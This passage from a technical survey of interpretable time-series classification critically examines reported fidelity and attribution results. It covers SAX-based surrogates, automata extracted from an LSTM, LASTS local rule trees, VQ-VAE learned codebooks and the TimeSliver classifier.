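Answering "five" every time would give the same accuracy, because 252 of the 1,024 possible series contain exactly five ones. The formula suggests a possible cause. In the class "five", ones and zeros are equally common at each position. If they also get equal attention, both have the maximum value at every position, and every series scores a perfect 1 for that class. A bag of patterns, which ignores positions, could count the ones easily.

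### An automaton for a recurrent network

A recurrent network processes a series step by step, so a diagram of states with arrows between them is a natural way to explain it. In *A Global Post hoc XAI Method for Interpreting LSTM Using Deterministic Finite State Automata* (December 2024), Gupta, Qureshi and Longo tried to extract such a diagram, called a deterministic finite automaton, from an LSTM trained on SAX letters. The automaton has a fixed set of states and starts in one of them. Each letter moves it to exactly one next state, and the state it ends in determines the label.

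An LSTM's internal state is a list of numbers that can take endlessly many values. Gupta and colleagues first ran a set of series through the trained network and recorded this list after every letter. They then grouped similar lists into $K$ clusters, and each cluster became a state of the automaton. For every state $i$ and letter $s$, they counted how often the network moved to each state $k$ and kept only the most frequent move:

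$$T(i, s) = \arg\max_k N_s(i, k)$$

Suppose the letter *c* led from state 1 to state 2 in 30 cases and to state 3 in 25 (invented counts). The automaton always moves to state 2, so it differs from the network in 25 of the 55 cases. Such errors build up along a series. If each move had an independent 0.95 probability of being right, the automaton would match the network on all 24 letters of a series only 29% of the time, though it can return to the correct state after an error.

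Finally, Gupta and colleagues chose as accepting states, which determine the label, the states where series most often ended. As they describe it, this step does not ensure that an accepting state is typical of one class.

Gupta and colleagues tested the method mainly on ItalyPowerDemand, which contains 1,096 daily curves of electricity use with 24 readings each. The task is to tell whether a day falls between October and March or between April and September. The LSTM's best accuracy on the test series was 96.4%, which it reached with three, five and seven letters. Gupta and colleagues claim "high fidelity" between automaton and network in the abstract and call the best result a strong alignment in the conclusion. The reported figures are all for automata with six states. They used 15% of the series for validation, and the number of matches can be calculated by assuming that this was 164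 series.

| Letters | LSTM layers and units | Fidelity | Matches out of 164 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 layer, 16 units | 58.5% | 96 |
| 3 | 1 layer, 16 units | 53.0% | 87 |
| 5 | 2 layers, 16 units | 52.4% | 86 |
| 3 | 2 layers, 64 units | 47.6% | 78 |

The classes are two halves of the year, so they should be close to equal in size. A network that is right 96% of the time must therefore use the two labels about equally often. Random guessing would match the network on about 82 of the 164 series. It would reach 96 or more matches about 2% of the time, and the best of four sets of random guesses would do so about 7% of the time. The best automaton's result is therefore hard to distinguish from chance, and one of the other automata did worse than guessing. Gupta and colleagues also scored the automata on the same validation series they built them from, which should have made the task easier.

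If the network was about as accurate on the validation series as on the test series, even the best automaton labelled at most about 62% of the validation series correctly. Its six-state diagram is easy to follow, but it describes a process that is much less accurate than the network, which makes few mistakes on this task.

Gupta and colleagues also report that the method works on a synthetic dataset of 20 noisy waves, but the fidelity they mention, 0.5305, doesn't support this. It can't be a share of 20 series, because that would have to be a multiple of 0.05. The same number appears in the table as the figure for three letters, so it may be a mistake.

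Gupta and colleagues trained no LSTM on the original numbers, so the study can't measure what was lost by converting them to letters. The 96% accuracy suggests that letters in their original order preserve most of what this task needs. BOSS, which ignores the order of its words, did much worse on the same dataset, but it had 67 training series, compared with over 700 for the LSTM.

### Local trees for models that work on numbers

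The transformers' tables and the automaton both imitate networks trained on letters. *Understanding Any Time Series Classifier with a Subsequence-based Explainer* (Spinnato, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) addresses the harder case of a classifier that works on numbers. Its method, LASTS, explains one decision at a time by building a small surrogate for it, without access to the classifier's internals.

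LASTS uses an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that compress a series into a few numbers and rebuild it from them. For CBF, the dataset of simulated cylinders, bells and funnels, the autoencoder compresses 128 readings into two numbers. Small changes to the compressed numbers produce new series that still look realistic, which is hard to do by changing the readings directly.

To explain a decision, LASTS compresses the series and samples points around the compressed version. It searches for the nearest point that the classifier labels differently when rebuilt as a series. It then generates 500 synthetic series around that point, close to the boundary where the classifier's label changes, and has the classifier label them all.

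LASTS uses SAX only at this stage, to convert the synthetic series to letters. It then uses the SEQL search, as Mr-SEQL does, to pick the runs of letters that best separate the two sides of the boundary. It records whether each series contains each run and fits a decision tree to this table. A path through the tree gives a rule. In one CBF example, the classifier's label was "bell", and the rule was that a series is a bell if it contains a certain rising pattern and not otherwise. LASTS displays the pattern as a piece of curve, so a reader doesn't have to decode the letters. Its other outputs, a map of important readings and a set of example series, don't involve SAX.

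Spinnato and colleagues tested the trees on four datasets with two classifiers (a deep network called ResNet and nearest-neighbour classification). The version they chose as best overall had a fidelity of 98% to 100%. A single SAX tree for the whole dataset reached 78% to 97%.

The local trees' near-perfect fidelity is much weaker evidence than it looks. Each tree distinguishes only between the class that the classifier gave to one series and all other classes, and Spinnato and colleagues score it on that same series, as rebuilt by the autoencoder. The right answer is always "the same class", so a tree that gave this answer to every series would have a fidelity of 100%. The single global tree had a harder test because it had to tell the classes apart on up to 50 different series. Its fidelity of 78% to 97% is therefore the better guide to how well a SAX surrogate can imitate a model that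 works on numbers. The lowest figure was for ResNet on ECG200, where calling every beat normal would be right about two thirds of the time.

The precision of the rules, meaning the share of synthetic series satisfying a rule that the classifier labels as the rule predicts, is more informative. LASTS balances the two sides of the boundary, so a rule unrelated to the classifier would be right about half the time. In a further test with ROCKET on 15 datasets, the rules for the actual decision had an average precision of 91% to 100%, depending on the dataset. The counterfactual rules, which describe what would have led to a different label, averaged 78% to 99%.

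On ItalyPowerDemand, the two figures were 99% and 94%. Both are far higher than the automaton's 58.5%, but the automaton is meant to describe every decision of the network, while a LASTS rule only has to hold among variations of one series. Spinnato and colleagues also measured precision on the same synthetic series they used to fit the tree, so fresh series would probably give lower figures. Many counterfactual rules apply to very few cases. On ECG200, they covered about 2% of the synthetic series, or around ten out of 500.

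SAX patterns worked well in these surrogates. On GunPoint, the trees matched the classifiers in 98% of cases with SAX patterns but in only 84% to 86% with shapelets, although both versions generated the synthetic series in the same way. The fidelity test is lenient, but the shapelet trees still failed it more often. This may be because LASTS uses a distance cut-off to mark each shapelet as present or absent in a series, which discards the finer information that shapelets normally provide. SAX was also faster on CBF, where finding the patterns took about 9 seconds, compared with 60 for shapelets.

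The rules record whether a pattern occurs but not how often, so if a classifier recognised mutant worms by counting a repeated move, the rules would miss the reason. They also describe how the classifier behaves on series rebuilt by an autoencoder, and these lack some of the original detail. On Libras, a dataset of hand movements, the classifier gave 9% of series a different label after they were rebuilt.

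Spinnato and colleagues also tested whether their maps of important readings are faithful. They built six artificial classifiers that respond only to a known pattern, and the maps had a lower typical error than SHAP's for four of them. They report no such test for the SAX rules, although the same classifiers would suit it well.

### Surrogates since 2025

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared networks trained on numbers with networks trained on letters and also included the retraining baseline. The 2025 follow-up by Schwenke and colleagues gives deep networks symbols together with higher-level features of the series, but its abstract doesn't mention agreement with a network trained on the numbers.

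Other researchers have changed what the symbols stand for. *TSProto* (Bobek and Nalepa, 2025) takes the segments that matter most to a classifier, groups similar ones into prototypes, and builds a transparent surrogate from them. Its symbols therefore depend on the model's behaviour, whereas SAX defines its letters without reference to any model. This might help the surrogate keep the distinctions the model uses, but it still needs a fidelity test, because a surrogate can use the right segments and combine them incorrectly.

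Ferfoglia's doctoral thesis avoids the need for a surrogate by introducing STELLE, a classifier based on signal temporal logic, the language of the rules in the capture-the-flag experiment. STELLE produces its predictions and explanations through the same internal mechanism, so the explanations don't have to be checked for fidelity to a separate model. But a hospital that already uses an opaque classifier would have to replace it with STELLE to benefit.

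## Do learned symbols, or symbols used beside the numbers, lose less?

SAX defines its letters without using the data. A network can instead learn its symbols from the data, and each symbol can then stand for a whole shape. A classifier can also keep the original numbers and use letters only beside them. Both approaches can preserve more of the signal than SAX does, but they give up some of the readability of SAX letters.

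### How a network learns its own symbols

The usual method is the vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), which van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017) introduced in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*. Between the network that compresses the input (the encoder) and the one that rebuilds it (the decoder) is a codebook, a list of $K$ vectors called codes. The encoder turns a stretch of the series into a vector $z$, and the program looks up the nearest code:

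$$k = \arg\min_j \|z - e_j\|$$

The decoder receives only that code, $e_k$, and rebuilds the stretch from it. The number $k$ is the symbol.

Suppose the codebook holds (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the encoder turns a stretch of the series into (0.9, 0.2). The squared distances to the codes are 0.05, 1.45 and 3.65, so the stretch gets symbol 1 and the decoder receives (1, 0) instead of (0.9, 0.2).

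Training adjusts the encoder, the decoder and the codes together by minimising

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \|\mathrm{sg}[z] - e_k\|^2 + \beta\,\|z - \mathrm{sg}[e_k]\|^2$$

where $x$ is the original stretch, $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt one, and sg tells the training procedure to treat the quantity in brackets as a constant. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second moves the chosen code towards the encoder's output, here from (1, 0) towards (0.9, 0.2). The third pulls the encoder's output towards the code, so that the two don't drift apart. Van den Oord and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.25 and found that values from 0.1 to 2 made little difference. Choosing the nearest code is an abrupt step with no usable gradient, so training copies the gradient from the decoder's input straight back to the encoder's output. Each code ends up summarising a cluster of encoder outputs, as *Generative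 Models* (2026) puts it.

A learned codebook can preserve content while losing a lot of detail. Van den Oord and colleagues encoded speech as a sequence 64 times shorter than the recording, using 512 possible codes. The rebuilt recordings had the same words, but the waveform was quite different and the intonation had changed. Such codes suit speech transcription, but they are a poor way to explain a model that judges the speaker's mood, because intonation helps convey mood.

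A codebook can also separate shapes that SAX merges, such as the gentle fall 6, 5, 4 and the spike 5, 15, −5, by giving each its own code. However, training reduces the average error, so a shape that is rare in the training data may never get one. If the spike has no code, the program would replace it with the nearest code, even if the spike was the reason for the model's decision.

### A symbol that needs a picture

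With a four-letter alphabet, the SAX letter *d* means that a segment's average is more than 0.67 standard deviations above the mean. A learned code has no such definition, so a reader has to see it decoded or look at examples. *Decouple to Reuse* (2026), which uses learned codes in forecasting, plots the decoded shape of a code together with stretches that share it. Codes 68 and 250 are small local changes, 69 is a rise and 142 is a fall. Consecutive numbers don't imply similar shapes, so a reader who has learned codes 68 and 69 still can't guess what 70 looks like. The decoded shape is roughly an average, and stretches with the same code differ in height and in their smaller fluctuations.

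*ShapeLex* (2026) generates time series from written descriptions. It uses a codebook of 512 local shapes but keeps the position, length, mean and standard deviation of each piece as ordinary numbers. An explanation in this form could name a shape and also give its height in real units, which a SAX word alone cannot do.

The size of the vocabulary is hard to control. *Channel-wise Vector Quantization* (2026), a paper on images, describes a common failure called codebook collapse, in which only a few codes receive updates during training and the rest fall out of use. *Quantizing Space and Time* (2025) tested networks on hourly temperatures that round each component of the vector to a fixed grid instead of learning the codes. One network used 42 of 512 possible codes and had a mean squared error of 0.0102. Two others used 87 and 128 codes and had slightly higher errors. The network with the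 lowest error, 0.0023, used 313 of 4,096 codes, so a reader would have to learn 313 shapes to benefit from it.

Some of that benefit may be noise. In *TokAudit*, Guo and Chend (2026) simulated known curves, added new random noise to each one many times, rebuilt every noisy version from its codes and averaged the results for each curve. The distance from this average to the true curve is one part of the reconstruction error, and they count the rest as related to noise. In networks that give every time step its own symbol, a median of 96% of the improvement from a larger codebook was related to noise.

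The result was more mixed when each symbol stood for a window of 16 time steps, which is closer to what an explanation needs. When the codebook grew from 16 to 128 codes, noise accounted for about 84% of the improvement on noisy series but only 10% on cleaner ones. A larger codebook can therefore be worthwhile if the recordings are clean. On noisy recordings, a falling reconstruction error is weak evidence that the codes describe the curve any better.

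### An early attempt at readable codes

Le Naour and colleagues designed their 2023 network to meet their own five requirements for interpretable symbols. It has 32 codes, few enough to write as letters. Each block of the encoder applies a filter to three neighbouring positions and then halves the length of the sequence. To halve it, the block keeps either the values at even positions or those at odd positions, whichever set has the larger total magnitude. Always keeping the same set would normally make the codes depend on whether a pattern starts at an odd or an even position.

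On GunPoint, a dataset of hand movements, three blocks turn 150 readings into 19 codes. Each code depends on about 15 readings, so neighbouring codes overlap, unlike SAX segments. Le Naour and colleagues trained five networks with one to five blocks, then fitted a logistic regression to the presence or absence of single codes and pairs of codes. A penalty set most of the weights to zero and cut 1,126 possible features to 21. The strongest feature for the pointing class was *Fx*. These two letters mean nothing without the decoder, which draws them as a piece of curve that shows how the finger rises, whereas SAX could show two letters only as two flat steps.

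Le Naour and colleagues also say that the codes carry over easily to new series, but their results support this only for the shallow networks. With one block, the average absolute error was about the same on training and test series (0.044 and 0.045). With four blocks, it was 0.027 on training series and 0.085 on test series. Standard SAX can't overfit this way because it learns nothing from the training series.

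Across 25 UCR datasets, the learned codes averaged 79.3% accuracy, compared with 77.0% for SAX words with the SEQL search and 76.9% for SAX-VSM. Nearly all of the lead over SEQL comes from three datasets (ItalyPowerDemand, Wine and Worms), and on the other 22 it averages 0.1 percentage points. The learned codes used several levels of detail, while this version of SEQL did not use many window lengths at once. In tests by Le Nguyen and colleagues, adding window lengths helped SEQL much more than changing the type of word, so the extra levels might explain the lead.

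The learned symbols compare better with ordinary neural representations. TS2Vec and T-Loss, which describe each series with a vector that people can't interpret, reached 80.7% and 78.9% accuracy. Restricting the network to 32 decodable codes therefore reduced accuracy little, if at all, on these datasets. Le Naour and colleagues did not test whether people understood the decoded shapes.

### Are attributions better on codes than on numbers?

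Hahn and colleagues most directly compared raw series, SAX letters and learned codes as input for explanations. Their three datasets each had more than 10,000 training series and covered current and voltage in arc welding, vibrations from machine tools, and heartbeats in five classes. Besides SAX and VQ-VAE, they tested a discrete variational autoencoder (DVAE), which gives each code a probability and samples one during training instead of always taking the nearest one.

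They applied five attribution methods. Saliency maps measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the input, and integrated gradients add up these sensitivities along a path from a neutral input to the real one. RISE hides random parts of the input and scores each part by the average predicted probability when that part is visible. The other two methods were LIME and, for transformers only, attention maps.

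Hahn and colleagues used the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network without recurrence or attention, with all four kinds of input. The table shows its results on heartbeats.

| Input to the MLP | Agreement between methods | Deletion: saliency maps | Deletion: integrated gradients | Deletion: RISE | Deletion: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw series | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| SAX | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
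| VQ-VAE | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| DVAE | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Agreement is the average cosine similarity between the scores that different methods give to the same input. The deletion figures show how much more the network's performance drops when the program removes the parts marked important than when it removes random parts.

Attribution methods agreed more on SAX letters than on raw readings, but removing the parts they marked did less damage. Learned codes did better than SAX on this deletion test. Across the three datasets and the four methods that work with an MLP, VQ-VAE had a higher deletion score than SAX in nine of twelve comparisons, but a higher score than the raw series in only six.

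Agreement is higher partly because there are fewer units to score. Each learned code stands for 25 time steps. Suppose one method puts all its weight on instant 47 and another puts it on instant 48. Their cosine similarity is 0 on raw readings but 1 if both instants belong to the same code. Averaging the raw scores over the same stretches before comparing them would remove this advantage, but Hahn and colleagues did not do so. Cosine similarity also needs a baseline. Two long lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a similarity of about 0.75, so 0.71 may reflect little agreement.

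The deletion scores have a different problem. The program replaced deleted segments of raw series with a fixed value such as zero, but it replaced deleted codes with the "unknown" code, which had also replaced 10% or 15% of the codes at random during training. A network trained with missing codes should be less affected by a missing segment, however well the attribution identified it. Subtracting the effect of random removal only partly corrects for this. The lower scores for SAX on heartbeats are therefore weak evidence that its attributions are less faithful.

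The machine-tool data are little help with either question. About 96% of the series belong to one class, so a model that always chose it would have an average F1 score of 0.49 over the two classes. (F1 combines the share of a class's members that a model finds with the share of its labels for that class that are correct.) Two of the networks trained on raw series had exactly this score under random removal, and their deletion scores were all close to zero. They had probably learned to give every series the same label, so no part of the input affected their output.

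Hahn and colleagues conclude that codes keep explanations faithful without reducing classification performance, but the paper has no table of accuracy on intact series. Each explanation in the study also comes from the network it explains. The study never uses codes to explain a network trained on numbers, so it doesn't address the disagreement that Schwenke and Atzmueller found between such networks.

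### Checking a pattern against the training data

Codes do make one new check possible. Hahn and colleagues call it Similar Subsequence Accuracy (SSA). For each test series, the program finds the code with the highest attribution and takes a run of up to three codes starting there. It looks for training series that have the same run at the same position and counts how many belong to the same class as the test series. For each class $c$ it adds up these counts, and SSA is the average over the classes:

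$$\mathrm{SSA} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \frac{\text{matching series of class } c}{\text{all matching series}}$$

If the run *7, 3* in a normal heartbeat also occurs in 40 training beats and 34 of those are normal, a display could note beside the highlighted stretch that 85% of the matching beats are normal, and a doctor could look through all 40. Discrete symbols make this practical because a stretch of raw readings almost never recurs exactly. LIME had the best SSA on all three datasets.

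SSA tests whether a pattern is typical of a class, which need not mean that the model uses it. The network affects the score only through the attribution being tested. If a network relied on a quirk unrelated to the disease, a faithful attribution would point to the quirk and score low, while an unfaithful one that pointed to a textbook symptom would score high. An attribution to a quirk would also score high if the quirk happened to be common in one class of the training data, such as a sensor fault at the hospital that supplied most of the abnormal beats. SSA also treats stretches with the same code as alike, so it can't reveal a codebook that merges shapes a doctor would separate.

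### Keeping the numbers and adding letters

TimeSliver, the classifier of Pandey and colleagues, processes each series in two ways, one using the original numbers and the other using letters, and combines the results at the end. For the numbers, small filters run over the series and produce a list of responses for every segment. For the letters, the program assigns each reading a letter according to its value, without averaging first, and records what share of each segment's readings has each letter. Pandey and colleagues used between 10 and 70 letters, depending on the dataset.

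If $Z_{ki}$ is the share of letter $i$ in segment $k$ and $Q_{kj}$ is the response of filter $j$ to that segment, TimeSliver computes

$$P_{ij} = \sum_k Z_{ki}\,Q_{kj}$$

and a final layer multiplies each $P_{ij}$ by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each class. For example, take three segments in which the letter *c* has shares of 0, 0.5 and 1, and a filter responds with 4, 2 and −1. The products are 0, 1 and −1, so this entry of $P$ is 0. The letters act as weights on the filter responses. The first segment has the strongest response, but it adds nothing to the entry for *c* because it contains no *c*.

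TimeSliver avoids the hard limit that SAX puts on a classifier because its filters work on the numbers, so they can respond differently to two readings that share a letter. The letters don't discard any of the responses either. In a series with a single variable, they divide each filter's total response into parts, and adding the entries of $P$ over all letters gives back that total because the shares in a segment add up to 1.

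Because $P$ is a sum over segments, TimeSliver can calculate how much each segment raised or lowered the class score. It then separates the positive and negative contributions and rescales them, so they no longer add up exactly to the score. Leaving out the rescaling made the attributions only slightly less accurate in tests.

Pandey and colleagues tested the attributions on four synthetic datasets where they knew which time points determined the class. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every relevant point ranks above every irrelevant one.

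| Synthetic dataset | TimeSliver | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| FreqSum | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| SeqComb-UV | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| SeqComb-MV | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| LowVar | 0.99 | 0.96 |

TimeSliver's lead was much smaller on real data. Nobody knows which points matter in those datasets, so Pandey and colleagues hid all but the top-ranked points, retrained several networks and measured their accuracy as more points were revealed. Averaged over all the amounts revealed, accuracy on sleep recordings was 84.0% with TimeSliver's ranking and 83.2% with integrated gradients. On FordA, a dataset for diagnosing machine faults, the figures were 93.9% and 93.7%. The paper's abstract reports an 11% improvement, which combines gains of about 18% on the synthetic datasets and 2% on the real ones.

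The sleep result is also odd because the average with points hidden was 84%, although no network in the study exceeded 78% on the complete recordings. Pandey and colleagues infer that some stretches of the recordings mislead the networks. Alternatively, the pattern of hidden points may reveal the label, since the ranking is calculated for a particular class.

TimeSliver's accuracy is good overall but uneven. On 26 datasets with several variables per series, it averaged 75.6%, compared with 69.2% for Mr-SEQL and 70.2% for ROCKET. But on the sleep recordings it reached 72%, six points below a network of filters without letters, and on FordA it was five points behind the best alternative. A classifier that keeps the numbers can therefore still lose accuracy, because other parts of its design can be restrictive.

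To find out what the letters contribute, Pandey and colleagues replaced them with a continuous projection of the raw readings. On one synthetic dataset, attribution quality fell from 0.94 to 0.66, while accuracy hardly changed (93% and 91%). They report a drop of 38%, though the rounded figures give 30%. The average drop over the four synthetic datasets was 17%. They say quality drops because raw values act as weights, so a large reading gets a large attribution even if it is irrelevant, whereas a letter counts the same whether it stands for a high or low value.

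It is less clear whether the weights have to be letters. Switching to ABBA's symbols or to SFA changed attribution quality by no more than 0.01, and on FreqSum the number of letters made little difference once there were more than four. The benefit may come simply from using weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Pandey and colleagues could test this with ranges that overlap smoothly, so that a reading near a breakpoint counts partly towards each side.

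TimeSliver's explanation also contains no letters. A cardiologist looking at the explanation for an ECG200 beat would still see 192 scores or a coloured curve. The method could produce a symbolic summary, because adding up the weighted entries of $P$ for one letter gives that letter's total contribution to the class score. A doctor could check a summary such as "Readings in the highest range counted most towards abnormal". But Pandey and colleagues report scores by time only.

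### Letters as input to language models

Language models take sequences of symbols as input, so a time series can be converted to symbols for them. *InstructTime++* (2026) gives a language model learned codes for classification and lists information lost in compression as a primary concern. In QABBA, Carson and colleagues turned series into ABBA symbols and trained Mistral-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, to predict a number from them. The model had a lower error than the best earlier methods on 9 of 16 tasks. They did not give the same model the original numbers, so we can't tell how much the symbols contributed. They also measured only prediction error.

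In *MAESTRO*, Mohapatra, Sui and colleagues (2025) tested their system with and without SAX. The system uses a transformer to combine data from several sensors and reserves an extra letter for a sensor that has stopped working. With SAX, accuracy rose from 69% to 77% on a stress-detection dataset and from 78% to 88% on a dataset of 19 physical activities. Accuracy changed by only one point each on another activity dataset and a set of hospital records. Letters can evidently help a large network as well as a simple classifier, perhaps because they suppress small disturbances.

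None of this makes the models easier to explain, because a network that takes letters as input is as opaque as one that takes numbers. Mohapatra and colleagues describe part of their system as "black-box specialization". A language model could write a fluent explanation of why *bdca* means an abnormal beat, but it would need the same tests of fidelity and faithfulness as any other explanation.
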